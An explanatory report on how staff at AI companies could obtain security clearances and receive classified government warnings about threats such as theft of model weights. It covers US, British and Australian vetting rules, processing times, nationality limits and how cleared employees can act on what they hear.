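# Security clearances and classified warnings for AI company staff in emergencies

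## Why would an AI company need classified information in an emergency?

Intelligence agencies sometimes discover threats to artificial intelligence (AI) companies that the companies cannot detect themselves. For example, an agency may learn what a hacking group plans to steal by intercepting its messages or recruiting someone inside it. Most of what agencies learn this way is classified information, which a government protects by law because its disclosure could damage national security. Ordinarily, only people the government has vetted may receive it, and few employees of AI companies have been vetted. Officials who know about a threat may therefore have no lawful way to discuss it in time with the engineers who could stop it.

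In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service is reading the private messages of a foreign hacking group. One message contains a working administrator's login for some servers at an AI company. The servers store the weights of the company's newest model, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the company's safeguards. The group has not used the login yet, and the company has noticed nothing. An intruder with a valid login would look much like an employee at work.

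Real events come close to this. In July 2025, *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, described the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party. According to CSET, even developing the option to secure some model weights against states could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that large numbers of untrusted people are using. Stolen logins are also a common problem. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals had taken billing records and access secrets (the keys that let people and programs into a system) from Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered that breach on October 6. On October 24, an intruder reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider.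 The company was still revoking compromised credentials in November. Fireworks was responding to a theft that had already happened, but the company in the invented case could still prevent one if somebody warned it.

### The two directions of sharing

Companies can see activity on their own systems that governments want to know about. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, lists the useful material: patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what a model can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. She would leave out identifiable user logs and proprietary information.

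Some of this reporting already happens voluntarily. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of a US House committee a classified briefing on the cyber threats from their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes making reporting a legal duty. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed.

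The information mostly belongs to the companies, and they can decide to send it, but the law gives them reasons to keep quiet. Hersman points out that export-control law can punish a company for transmitting weapons-related findings, and that rivals who pool information may run into antitrust law. A legislature can fix these problems with a duty to report or a protection from liability.

It is harder for the government to warn a company than for a company to report an incident to the government. The official who wants to give the warning may be relying on another agency's report, the person who needs it may not be eligible to hear it, and a disclosure can't be undone. Agencies also have less incentive to share. A company that reports an incident may get help in return, while an agency that warns a company risks a source it may have spent years developing, mostly for someone else's benefit.

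In July 2026 Hersman said that the US government and frontier AI companies lacked a two-way classified channel. A month earlier the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had given defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. Those partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet personnel, but the memorandum does not require either. Hersman objects that the guidance centres on cyber threats and leaves the partnerships ad hoc.

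### What a warned company can do within hours

The obvious step in the hypothetical case is to revoke the stolen credentials. To do that, the company needs to know which login the group holds, or at least which system it opens. It also needs to know whether the group has already been inside, because an intruder who has set up a second way in can still get in after the login is revoked. A company that hears only that "someone has one of your logins" can still replace all of them, but that locks out its staff and breaks the automated programs that depend on those logins.

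The company can also isolate the weights by cutting the storage servers off from the network and blocking large transfers. For this, it needs to know which model the group is after and whether copying has begun. It would also badly want to know if an employee is helping the group, since that employee might be among the people it asks to isolate the weights. Isolation works best for a model still in development. Once a model is in public use, copies of its weights sit on the machines that answer customers, and isolating all of those machines means shutting down the service.

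If the danger is that someone will misuse a model through ordinary access, the company can suspend their accounts. To do this, it needs identifiers such as account names, payment details and network addresses, or failing those, a description of the behaviour to look for. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public advisory issued in September, gives such descriptions for distillation. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. The three US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one customer would produce. They also recommend altering the answers that suspected accounts receive, which is less noticeable than suspension and makes the copying less useful.

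A company that can't separate the dangerous accounts from the rest may have to suspend everyone. Something similar happened in June 2026, though the cause was a suspected flaw in a model's safeguards, not an intruder. Three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government issued a directive restricting access. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic then cut off all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. The company disputed the order and called the flaw narrow. Access returned on June 30, eighteen days after the government stepped in. Hersman blames the improvised handling of the episode partly on the lack of a "shared factual basis" between the company and the government.

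Delaying a release requires the least technical detail and probably the most persuasion. The executives who decide will want to know which capability worries the government, who is waiting to use it, and what would make release safe. Companies sometimes restrict releases based on their own evidence. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers, as Axios reported. But a company's own tests can only show what a model can do, not that a particular foreign weapons programme is stuck on exactly the problem the model solves.

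In all four cases, the less a company is told, the more broadly it has to act. That is a reason for governments to be precise, but a precise warning can reveal how the government got its information. The hacking group may mistake the replacement of every login for routine maintenance, but if the company cancels only one, an hour after a member of the group sent it to a friend, the group will start to wonder whether someone is reading its messages.

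Often a company needs only an unclassified warning, such as "this login is compromised", and not an account of how anyone found out. The distillation advisory is good evidence for this. In it, the agencies named six Chinese companies and listed many of the models they had copied from, and anyone may pass the document on. But publishing it informed the accused at the same time as the victims. That matters little when the campaigns are so large and have been running since at least late 2024. If a login has leaked but hasn't been used, a public warning might prompt the group to use it at once. And when only a handful of people know about the leak, even a one-sentence warning to the company may reveal classified information.

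### What makes a warning classified

The American rules matter most here because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into one of the listed categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. There are three levels: information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

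Because of the ownership condition, the company can normally use the discovery as it likes if it finds the intruder in its own records. The same fact can be Top Secret if an intelligence service learns it from an intercepted message.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. To receive any of it, the person must also, under the 2009 White House order, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that they need the particular information for a task. In the invented case, the company's head of security has a need to know about the stolen login, but a cleared chip designer does not. If the warning were about a release, the chief executive might be the one who needs to know, so it is hard to predict whom a company should have cleared.

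Secrecy mainly protects "sources and methods", the people and techniques an agency used to obtain its intelligence. Officials ordinarily set classification to end after ten years, or at most 25. But information that would reveal a human source can stay classified for up to 75 years under the implementing regulations, published online in eCFR's *Subpart B—Classification*.

Originator control is the rule that whoever produced a piece of intelligence must approve sharing it with anyone new. In the United States, it applies to reports that carry a special marking. The rules for that marking are in *Application of Dissemination Controls*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Recipients need advance permission to send a marked report beyond its original readership or to take investigative, operational or legal action on it,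 so an official can know about the stolen login without being free to act on it.

### The case for secrecy

The main reason for all this is a good one, though some of it may be bureaucratic habit. ODNI reserves originator control for a few kinds of intelligence, including reports that would let a reader identify a source or technique that an opponent could then defeat. Suppose the service warns the company, the login stops working, and the hacking group works out why. The group then moves to another messaging system, and the service can no longer see the group's next target, which may be the same company. If the information came from a person inside the group, that person may go to prison or die. An agency that hesitates may be weighing the harm to one company against the loss of all future warnings from that source.

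A source protects people only if someone acts on its information, and the rules recognise this. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and under the 2009 White House order they must not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Originators who receive a request to share information must consider the benefit of sharing it and the risk of refusing. But these rules mostly help people who are already eligible for access, and most of an AI company's engineers are not.

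The timetable is also poorly suited to a break-in. Under the ODNI guidance, an originator has three days to review a request to pass on a marked report, and generally no more than seven to decide. Urgent requests get an answer within 24 hours, but a group with a working login could finish stealing model weights before then. A separate emergency rule allows agencies to share the information with people who have no clearance when an answer is needed in under eight hours to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but it is not obvious that the theft of model weights would qualify.

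### Three barriers

In the invented case, one reason the warning might not arrive is that the head of security may have no clearance. Hersman expects the number of cleared staff at AI companies to stay small, because vetting private-sector staff is slow and clearances will be limited to US citizens, which many employees are not.

Even if the company's head of security has a clearance, a report may be too sensitive for its originator to release. Someone must then write a version that leaves out the source but still tells the company enough to act on.

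The service and the company may also be in different countries. An American agency may give another agency's report to a foreign government only with the originating agency's consent, or under a statute, the rules of the 2009 White House order or the President's direction. For this purpose, the order counts an international organisation of governments as a foreign government. Nobody has yet created an international body to receive and send warnings of AI emergencies, but if governments founded one, American officials would have to follow the same rules when sharing reports with it. Other states attach their own conditions to the secrets they share.

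## How does an AI company employee get a security clearance, and who cannot?

An employee of an American AI company can get a security clearance only if a government body, called the sponsor, decides that it needs to show them classified information. The employee must also be a US citizen, with rare exceptions. After that, staff of private companies wait about six and a half months on average for a Secret clearance and eight months for Top Secret. A government that starts the process when it learns of a threat will therefore almost always finish too late, and will have to rely on people it has already cleared.

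### From sponsor to secrecy agreement

Most company employees who get clearances find a sponsor through a contract. When a firm takes on classified work for the Pentagon, it can put forward the employees who will do that work. AI companies with defence contracts can get some of their staff cleared this way, but only those who need access for the contract, so the engineers who adapt a model for a military customer may get clearances while those who guard its weights do not.

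The applicant then fills in a long online questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use, much of it going back ten years. Mistakes cost time. In the spring of 2026 investigators sent back 2.9% of applications, and each took an average of 12.5 days to put right, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). (The council is a group of senior officials who oversee vetting across the federal government.)

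The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency, carries out most of the investigations. Its investigators check police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they usually also interview the applicant and people who know them. Other officials then read the file and decide whether to trust the applicant, a stage called adjudication. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025), the agency makes 85% of these decisions for the federal government.

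Refusals are rare. The head of the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This figure overstates how open the system is, because sponsors seldom put forward people they expect to fail, and ineligible people are never counted. Contractors' employees also have some protection against mistaken refusals, because officials must give their reasons in writing and the appeals office checks them. Over the previous year, the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

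A successful applicant then signs the nondisclosure agreement. Even a Top Secret clearance does not give access to all classified information. Intelligence from intercepted messages often belongs to a further category, Sensitive Compartmented Information. A cleared person can see it only after a read-in, a supervised disclosure that requires signing another secrecy agreement. The warning about the stolen login is in this category, so the company's head of security might hold a Top Secret clearance and still need a read-in before hearing it. Contractors on the committee complained that nominations for this category remained slow, though a pilot program in the Department of the Air Force had cut the time by 60 to 80%.

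Checks continue after an employee receives a clearance. Until recently, investigators rechecked each person's record every few years. DCSA ended nearly all of those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026 and now runs continuous automated record checks, which raise an alert if, for example, the person is arrested. About 984,000 company employees are in this system. An employee does not necessarily lose a clearance because of an alert, but it can delay a move to a new job. At a September meeting of the same committee, an executive from the contractor MANTECH reported that unresolved alerts had kept some employees out of new positions, according to ExecutiveGov.

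### How long it takes

DCSA gave its latest figures for company staff at that September meeting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published them.

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

These are averages over all cases, so a simple case may finish much sooner and a complicated one much later. Deciding a case takes longer than investigating it, which a DCSA adviser partly explained in March 2026. The agency had worked through many pending investigations, which sent a large number of finished files to the officials who make the decisions. By that month, those officials had a backlog of about 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases.

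Government-wide figures look much better, but they are a poor guide for an AI company's planning. For January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council put the whole process at 85 days for the group of cases that includes Secret clearances (the target is 40) and 148 days for the group that includes Top Secret (the target is 75). These figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases. They also mix company staff with a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out.

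The investigation stage allows a fairer comparison. Counting every case, DCSA's investigations in the spring of 2026 averaged 57 days for the Secret group and 82 for the Top Secret group, close to the 59 and 97 days for company staff. Investigations therefore don't seem to take much longer for company applicants, at least at the Secret level, and most of their extra delay probably comes at the decision stage.

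GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly all phases, and that initial Top Secret clearances generally took longer each year from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The government-wide Top Secret time has since fallen from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148. But the council warns that unfinished investigations are piling up again, which could slow everyone down.

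The quickest way around the wait is to hire someone who already has a clearance, though the new employer still needs a sponsor and a reason for the access. Within the Pentagon, accepting a person whom another office has already vetted takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Agencies can also make a preliminary decision after the early checks, which takes 24 days on average for the higher-risk group. That decision lets someone start a job but does not by itself entitle them to read classified information. DCSA can grant contractors' staff an interim clearance before the investigation ends, but it gives less access than a full one.

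### The programme for companies without a government contract

In principle, an AI company with no classified contract has another route. In *Executive Order 13549*, President Obama (2010) created a programme, run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal governments and the private sector. The department's 2023 *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* describes the later law. In 2013, Executive Order 13636 required DHS to speed up clearances for staff of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power and water that the country depends on. Priority went to places where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Congress wrote the programme into statute in 2015.

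The 2010 order covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure, employees who protect it, experts who assist it, and people who lead its coordinating bodies. It does not mention AI companies. A frontier developer might qualify as part of the information technology sector, especially if hospitals or power companies rely on its models. Even if it does not, the Secretary of Homeland Security may include anyone else who needs a clearance and cannot get one through a contract. The law is therefore little obstacle if the Secretary wants to clear the security chiefs of the leading AI companies.

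A company cannot nominate its own people. A federal employee must fill in a form with the nominee's name, employer and job, and justify the clearance in writing. A senior official in that employee's agency must then approve the nomination. After that, a DHS security specialist asks the nominee for a social security number and birth details and opens the usual questionnaire. So before an emergency, an AI company needs to know a federal employee who is willing to nominate its staff.

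The order sets the normal ceiling at Secret. A sponsor can approve access to Top Secret or compartmented information only case by case, after finding that the applicant has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for it. This is awkward for AI companies because the warnings they most need from intelligence agencies, about state hackers and recruited insiders, are likely to come from the most sensitive sources. A sponsor could argue that a company holding valuable model weights has a foreseeable need, but would have to do so for each person.

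The programme is small. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), a notice from the cybersecurity agency within DHS, lowered the expected number of nominations from 660 a year to 550. Those nominations cover every critical sector, and the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff handled them. The figure is a forecast of paperwork, not a quota or a count of clearances granted. Nominating ten people at each of ten AI companies would add 100 cases, nearly a fifth of the expected annual total.

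The programme still exists in 2026 but is not working well. Richard Dejausserand, the DHS official who oversees much of it, described the problems at two meetings of its advisory committee. SLTPS-PAC's *Transcript* (2026) records him saying in January that there was no clear policy on who may nominate people. The Energy Department was submitting names and the Treasury was asking DHS to pay for clearances, both without the agreements that DHS requires. DHS was also reviewing the 2010 order, with the aim of updating it.

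Little had changed by July. In SLTPS-PAC's *Meeting Transcript* (2026), Dejausserand calls the clearance process "a hot mess" and mentions a Texas police lieutenant on a child exploitation task force whose clearance had been pending for eight months. DHS's security office was undergoing a major reorganisation. Nine of the committee's eleven non-federal seats were empty, and CISA had no member on it. According to the SLTPS-PAC (2026) minutes, the committee started with a web page and member recruitment, and left the clearance process for a later phase.

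Officials gave no count of private-sector clearances at either meeting, and DCSA's published averages are for contractors' staff. One lieutenant's case is weak evidence, but there is little reason to expect an AI company's nominee to move faster through the same office unless someone senior intervened.

### Where a cleared person can read a secret

A facility clearance, which is separate from a personal clearance, allows a company to hold or work with classified information. If the company has no facility clearance, a head of security with a personal clearance can read a classified report in a government office, but normally can't take a copy back to work, receive one by email or discuss it in a company meeting room. Under Obama's order, the Pentagon or another responsible agency must inspect and accredit any private premises where people use or store classified material.

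The nearest government room may be some distance away. DHS counts about 87 fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, that have rooms for Secret material. Dejausserand confirmed in January that the rooms DHS certifies are not suitable for compartmented intelligence. A visitor also needs someone to confirm their clearance to the host in advance. In July, DHS promised to publish guidance on how to do this and how to get into the more secure rooms, because members of the public had asked so often. The procedure is worth rehearsing for an AI company, since an employee who first learns it on the night of an attack could lose hours.

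A company that wants to hold classified material needs a sponsor too, usually an agency or a contractor that will give it classified work. In 2015, Executive Order 13691 added another route through voluntary agreements with DHS on cyber threats. Some of the company's leaders, including its most senior manager and its security officer, must hold clearances themselves, so a foreign chief executive can be an obstacle even if the engineers are eligible for clearances.

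DCSA aims to finish vetting a company and its ownership within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. These targets do not include the time needed to build a secure room. Contractors told NISPPAC in March that accreditation of physical facilities was taking 12 to 18 months. Approval of a classified computer system took another 64 days on average. A new pilot scheme may help by letting small contractors and universities use a provider's classified systems instead of building their own.

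A company that only wants to receive warnings may not need any of this. It can avoid the expense by sending two or three cleared people to a government room, but they come back without the document and have to act on what they remember.

### Non-citizens and dual nationals

Only US citizens can get a normal clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible no matter how long they have lived in the country. The main exception, in Executive Order 12968 (1995), allows an agency with a compelling reason to give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a particular project. The agency must be able to investigate the person's previous ten years, and may share only information that the United States would release to the person's country of citizenship.

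This exception suits a foreign scientist on a defence project much better than a security engineer waiting for a warning. Contractors' staff with limited access cannot see Top Secret information or intelligence, and a report on a hacking group's plans is intelligence. Without holding a clearance, non-citizens could still receive an unclassified version or, if the emergency rule applied, a classified one.

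The restriction affects a large share of the field. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working in the United States, 37% had taken their first degree there and 38% had taken it in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some people with foreign degrees have become Americans and some Americans study abroad. Conference authors also differ from company security staff, whose citizenship AI companies generally do not publish. Still, a frontier company probably could not get clearances for everyone it would want in a classified briefing.

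US citizens who hold a second nationality can get clearances, and a second passport is not in itself a ground for refusal. Officials look at whether the person has hidden it, has acted in a way that suggests a preference for the other country, or has relatives or property there that a foreign government could use to pressure them. An American with an Irish passport and no close ties to Ireland may notice no difference, but one whose parents live under a hostile government can expect more questions and a longer wait, even with a spotless record. The extra scrutiny follows from the purpose of vetting, but it affects AI companies heavily because they recruit from many countries.

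### Foreign owners and investors

When deciding whether to grant a company a facility clearance, the government considers whether foreign owners, lenders, directors or customers could influence the company in ways that would put secrets at risk. If they could, the company may have to accept restrictions, such as a board of cleared Americans who control the classified work. A foreign investor does not automatically disqualify a company, although a large stake with a board seat will attract much more attention than a small passive one.

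The paperwork alone can be slow. One question on the ownership form covers any agreements with foreign persons. A contractors' representative told NISPPAC that answering it took months of internal work, much of it on commercial arrangements unrelated to security. An AI company with customers, cloud providers and investors in dozens of countries would have many agreements to list. Companies must also report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence within 30 days, a short deadline for a business that raises money often.

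An individual employee can still hold a clearance through the DHS programme and read reports on government premises. That may be the more realistic arrangement for a company with complicated foreign investment.

### Britain and Australia

British rules are similar on sponsorship and looser on nationality. A government department, or a company approved for sensitive government work, has to sponsor each applicant. The ordinary clearance for Secret information, the Security Check, allows regular access to it and occasional supervised access to Top Secret information. Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret information requires Developed Vetting, which is much more intrusive.

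Officials normally look for five years of residence in Britain for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, because they need a history to check. Foreign citizens can hold the Security Check, though the government reserves some posts and some information for British nationals. So an Indian engineer who has spent six years in London might get access to British secrets, while the same engineer could not get an American clearance after six years in San Francisco. The supervised access to Top Secret material would also be useful for a one-off warning. Britain has less of an advantage in speed, since a Security Check usually takes weeks and Developed Vetting takes months. In 2023 the National Audit Office criticised the vetting service for delays.

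Australia's rules are closer to those of the United States. Applicants need a sponsor and must normally be Australian citizens with a background that officials can check. But the sponsoring agency can ask to waive the citizenship requirement for a particular person if it accepts the risk. This leaves the decision to the agency that knows why it needs the person, which seems sensible for emergencies. The waiver helps only if the agency has planned for it, because vetting at the Secret level still takes months.

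### A security team of ten

A hypothetical AI company in California has no classified contracts and no facility clearance. Its security team has ten members, six of them US citizens. On January 4, 2027, a federal agency agrees to sponsor everyone who is eligible, at Top Secret where it can justify that level. The table shows when each person could first hear a classified warning if the DHS programme processed people as fast as DCSA processes contractors' staff on average, which is a generous assumption.

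| Team members | Secret warning | Top Secret warning |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen who left a Top Secret defence job in 2026 | Possibly January | Possibly January |
| Three US citizens who have never held a clearance | About July 20 | About September 4 |
| US–Irish dual national | About July 20 | About September 4 |
| US citizen born in Iran, with parents there | Probably later than July, if at all | Probably later than September, if at all |
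| Indian citizen with permanent US residence | Not as a cleared employee | Not as a cleared employee |
| Canadian and Chinese citizens on work visas | Not as cleared employees | Not as cleared employees |
| British citizen in the London office with a Security Check | Not through a US clearance | Not through a US clearance |

If the warning about the stolen login arrives in March, at most one person can hear it in full. That person must travel to a government room, and must also be read in if the warning involves intercepted messages. The other nine can receive only what officials agree to declassify or release under emergency rules. By October, five or six people might be eligible, but the agency would probably tell only the one or two who needed the details.

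The London engineer's British clearance does not entitle them to American intelligence. The US government would first have to agree to share the report with Britain. The three non-citizens in California cannot get access this way, even though one of them may run the storage servers.

The agency would probably not sponsor all six citizens. It might choose two, because its programme is small and it must make a case for each nominee. The company would do well to suggest the former defence employee, who could be ready first, and someone with the authority to shut down servers at night. It should also avoid suggesting two people who take their holidays at the same time.

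## What can a cleared employee do with what they are told?

A cleared employee can hear a classified warning and question the officials who give it, but usually cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues. They may also need permission to act on it. Often they can give the company only an instruction that officials have approved, such as "cancel this login tonight", without the reason for it.

### From the phone call to the order

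Suppose the head of security in the invented case has a Top Secret clearance when the warning about the stolen login arrives. An official calls on an ordinary phone line and, because someone might be listening, says only that the head of security should come and hear something today. An impostor could make the same call, so the company should already have the agency's number and use it to call back.

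The agency may need time to work out whom to call. American intelligence reports often replace a US company's name with a vague description, to protect the privacy of Americans who turn up in foreign intelligence. An official who needs the real name must apply to have it "unmasked". GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) describes a case in which classified reports showed hackers targeting transport companies. The Transportation Security Administration had difficulty getting the companies' names, and could not warn them without those names.

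At the government office, the head of security leaves their phone outside, and the host checks their identity and clearance. Officials must already have decided that the head of security has a need to know, and the read-in takes place before anyone mentions the login.

The head of security will probably want to take notes. But under the 2009 White House order, paraphrasing classified information produces more classified information, so the notes need the same protection as the report. A company without a facility clearance has nowhere lawful to keep them, so they have to stay with the agency. This is a problem if the important detail is a long account name, because getting one character wrong could lead the company to disable the wrong account and leave the stolen login working. The agency can solve this by deciding that the account name, on its own, is safe to write down and take away.

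After a briefing, the head of security may not tell the company's chief executive or lawyers what it was about unless they have access too. People who sign the standard nondisclosure agreement promise to share classified information only after checking that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it, or after getting written permission. The promise still binds them after they leave the company, and disclosing intelligence from intercepted messages can bring up to ten years in prison. The Code of Federal Regulations defines access as the ability or opportunity to learn classified information, so talking where an engineer could overhear is risky even if the engineer isn't listening.

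An employee who is unsure whether a colleague may be told something has to ask. At a defence contractor, the company's own security officer handles such questions. For companies that receive secrets through the DHS programme for critical infrastructure, DHS takes on similar duties, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*. The employee then has to ask a government official, who may be hard to reach at night.

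If the report is under originator control, the head of security also needs permission to act on it. Before leaving the room, they should find out what the company may do, how soon, and how much of the reason they may give. Officials might ask the company to wait until midnight and replace a batch of other logins at the same time, so that the hacking group does not notice. Someone at the agency must be able to change these terms during the night, since the engineers may well find something unexpected.

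### Orders without reasons

The engineers who carry out the order probably have no clearance, but this may not matter if the order is simple. For example, an engineer can cancel a named login in a minute without knowing why.

Investigating whether the group has already got into the company's systems is much harder, because engineers have to judge what looks suspicious. An engineer who knows that a foreign group holds an administrator's login will look for hidden accounts and large file transfers, and will keep looking if the first few hours turn up nothing. An engineer who has only been asked to check certain servers may look for a fault and stop when they don't find one. The head of security can see that the search is going wrong but can't explain how they know.

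An order without a reason is also hard to believe. Criminals often pose as executives and make urgent, secret demands, and companies train their staff to refuse them. An engineer who gets a call at 2 a.m. telling them to disconnect the servers that hold the model weights, interrupt an expensive training run and ask no questions ought to be suspicious. A second cleared person can help by confirming the order. This also protects the company against a manager who invents a secret briefing to cover up a mistake.

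Many companies also require engineers to record why they changed an important system, which is a problem when the reason is classified. Recording the true reason puts classified information on an unclassified computer, which officials may then have to clean, while a false reason could mislead whoever investigates the incident later. The engineer could instead write "Security precaution, approved by the head of security", which is true and would reveal little to an intruder.

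Sometimes the engineers can find the evidence themselves. With the agency's permission, the head of security could ask them to review all recent activity on the weight servers. If they notice a strange login, the company can normally discuss it freely. But in the invented case the group has not used the login yet, so there is nothing to find. This approach is much more useful for detecting a break-in that has started than for preventing one.

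A company can do more if it prepares. The board could decide in advance that the head of security may replace logins or isolate the weights without giving a reason. Engineers could then practise both steps every few months, at unpredictable times. When a real order came, they would know how to carry it out, and neither they nor the hackers could easily tell it from a drill. The drills would interrupt work, but a company that has never isolated its weights will probably do it badly the first time.

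This kind of preparation works less well for delaying a release. Hundreds of employees may know the launch date, customers may be waiting, and nobody will believe the delay is a drill. The chief executive would have to defend the decision for weeks, so officials should brief the chief executive directly if they can. If only the head of security is cleared, the head of security can recommend a delay, and the chief executive must decide whether to trust that recommendation.

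### Company staff inside government centres

Some companies place a cleared employee in a government centre to work regularly with officials. This liaison can help while a warning is still being drafted. For example, an official writing about a stolen login might leave out the account name but include a paragraph about the hacking group that is hard to declassify. A liaison from the AI company could explain that its engineers need the account name and can manage without the paragraph.

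In 2023 GAO described the Energy Threat Analysis Center, a US Department of Energy pilot in which government and energy company analysts studied cyber threats together. The department wanted the centre to produce intelligence that companies could act on, and to help both sides better understand attackers' methods. Working together makes sense because each side knows things the other doesn't. A government analyst may know which foreign group wrote a piece of malicious software, while a power company engineer knows whether it could shut down a substation.

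Britain has a larger and longer-running scheme, Industry 100. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes in company employees for between one day a week and one day a month. Their employers keep paying them, and all of them need a Security Check clearance. The scheme gained 43 participants in the year to October 2025 and reached a record 160. Their recent work includes researching risks to aviation and helping to develop a system through which the NCSC shares threat data and indicators (technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses). The NCSC has also brought in more people with expertise in AI.

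The NCSC has also planned a separate group to track threats. Each organisation could put forward up to three people, who would need security checks and five years' continuous residence in Britain, according to ITPro's *Inside the NCSC's plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team*. Most members would probably come through Industry 100.

A part-time secondee is unlikely to be present when a warning arrives. Someone who attends one day a week is absent on four working days out of five, and someone who attends one day a month is absent on about nineteen out of twenty. They are useful in an emergency mostly because they already know which official to call, and that official already knows whether to trust them. An AI company that wants somebody present whenever a warning arrives would need a full-time post, or a rota shared with other companies.

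### Evidence on usefulness

Many companies and officials complain that secrecy hinders the sharing of cyber threat information. For its 2023 report, GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, mostly councils and information-sharing centres that represent infrastructure owners. It asked open-ended questions about what helped and hindered sharing, then counted the answers.

| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
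|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Information arrives late | 7 | 3 |
| Companies volunteer too little | 9 | 0 |
| Information is hard to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

Transport officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff can attend some agencies' classified briefings. Environmental officials had responded to the same problem by helping key people at water companies get clearances.

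But clearances would not fix some of the problems in the table, such as late or vague warnings. One industry council complained that the FBI waited until March 2022 to share information about attacks on election officials in October 2021. Another said that warnings could be vague, and that its members wanted technical details and advice on how to use them. The seven outside bodies are also a small group and not a random sample of companies, and GAO counted the obstacles people chose to mention but did not measure how much harm each one did.

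The interviews suggest that personal contact may matter as much as formal access. Twenty of the 21 bodies said strong relationships made sharing more effective. This supports creating liaison posts more than it supports clearing large numbers of employees and inviting them to occasional briefings.

These complaints go back to at least 2010, when GAO found that companies expected the government to give them timely, usable warnings, security clearances and access to classified information. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Tensions Between Public, Private Sector* reported that only 27% of the companies that answered GAO's survey said they received cyber threat information to a great or moderate extent. FCW's *How to fix information sharing, according to industry* (2017) covers testimony to Congress that November by Ann Barron-DiCamillo, an American Express executive who had run the government's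 cyber emergency team. She said that agencies still over-classified entire reports and that the clearance process discouraged her company from joining two DHS sharing programmes directly. If a large bank card company finds the process too burdensome, a young AI company probably will too.

The evidence from Industry 100 is more encouraging. NCSC staff rated over 80% of the secondees they hosted as at least "valuable" to the centre's work, though hosts may rate unpaid helpers generously. The ratings also measure what the government gained, whereas an AI company would want to know whether its secondee helped it stop an attack.

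American agencies gave classified briefings on a larger scale in March 2022, about three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They briefed companies that they thought Russian hackers might attack. The Record and CBS News reported that more than 100 companies took part, while Bing, reporting for Reuters, said hundreds. The Energy and Treasury departments hosted some of the briefings, according to CyberScoop's *White House issues call to action in light of new intelligence*.

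Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber adviser, publicly described the briefings on March 21. She said officials had seen "preparatory activity" and shared it with the companies, though an attack was not certain. She declined to name the sectors at risk, but the companies at the briefings already had a good indication because officials had invited those they thought might be affected.

The government can brief a large number of companies within about a week if enough of them have cleared staff. But the number of companies briefed only measures attendance. To judge whether the secret details helped, one would need to compare what those companies did next with what similar companies did after hearing only the public warning. That month, CISA and the FBI also held a conference call with infrastructure companies about the Russian threat and how to reduce it. A company that attended both the briefing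 and the call might have learned most of what it could use from the call.

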